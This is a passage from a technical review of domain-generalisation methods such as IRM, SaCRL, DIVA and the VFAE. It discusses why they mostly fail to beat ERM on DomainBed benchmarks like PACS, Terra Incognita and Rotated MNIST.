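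Jalaldoust and Bareinboim partly blame a mismatch between the invariance that methods assume and the invariance in real data. SaCRL's results on PACS fit this view. Sufficiency came closest to holding when photographs or cartoons were hidden, and separation did when paintings or sketches were hidden. In all four cases, a statistical test rejected even the closest criterion. DomainBed also weakens the idea that researchers simply chose the wrong one of the three criteria, because methods for each criterion failed to beat ERM on average.

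SaCRL's paper also attributes IRM's low score on Colored MNIST to IRM's use of the wrong criterion. That explanation is less convincing, because the digit satisfies both sufficiency and separation when the label frequencies are equal.

Weak optimisation probably explains some of the losses. On DomainNet, the best of IRM's 20 settings scored 36.0%, even when chosen on the test domain, while ERM, which has no penalty, scored 41.6%. A better optimiser might close this gap, but IRM would then only match ERM.

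### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shift

Defenders of IRM can reply that most of these data sets do not contain the problem it was designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, apart from Colored MNIST, the domains in DomainBed change how the images look but probably not which label belongs to an image. For example, a sketch and a photograph of a dog are both labelled "dog". When the labels agree in this way, keeping the whole image already satisfies the IRM condition, so the penalty does not favour shape over texture.

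CRO's results support this reply, since the method succeeded on reversed colours but not on PACS. IRM's 12-point lead over ERM on the coloured digits, when both had access to test data, also supports it. The network may have difficulty with PACS because it has never learned to recognise a sketched dog, rather than because it has learned a misleading rule.

The reply works less well for camera traps. Backgrounds and the mix of species both differ between locations, so a network can use the background as evidence for the animal. IRM still had no clear advantage over ERM on Terra Incognita, and it scored 50.9% against ERM's 52.7% when settings were chosen on the test domain. IRM might fail there for other reasons, such as changes in species frequencies, which can violate sufficiency even for features of the animal itself.

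If the reply is correct, it also limits the method's usefulness, because someone with photographs from several places would have to know that a spurious correlation changes between those places before expecting IRM to help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly point out that all such methods assume a form of invariance that nobody can test without data from the new domain. They also question whether the task is always reasonable, since anyone who needs to classify cartoons could collect and label a few instead of relying on photographs alone.

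### What remains untested for the other two methods

DomainBed's nine methods included neither the VFAE nor the conditional information bottleneck, and none of the comparisons from 2026 described here includes them either. The closest evidence comes from related methods.

DIVA, the autoencoder with separate parts for domain and label, averaged 97.2% on Rotated MNIST, and DomainBed's ERM averaged 98.0%. ERM was ahead only at the two extreme angles, 0 and 75 degrees, where it scored 95.6% and 96.7% and DIVA did worst. But DomainBed divided all the MNIST digits among the six angles, whereas the usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits. ERM therefore had more training images, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

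DomainBed's MMD method penalises differences in feature distributions between domains, using the same kind of distance as the VFAE. It has no decoder and does not receive s as an input, so its average of 66.8% is evidence about the penalty only.

The original VFAE would need changes to run on these benchmarks, because a new camera or art style is a value of s that its encoder was not trained on. The conditional bottleneck does not need s for new images, so it could use the hospital in Camelyon17 as s during training and then classify patches from a new hospital. On iWildCam, the same approach would push z towards independence from the camera, which conflicts with predicting the species.
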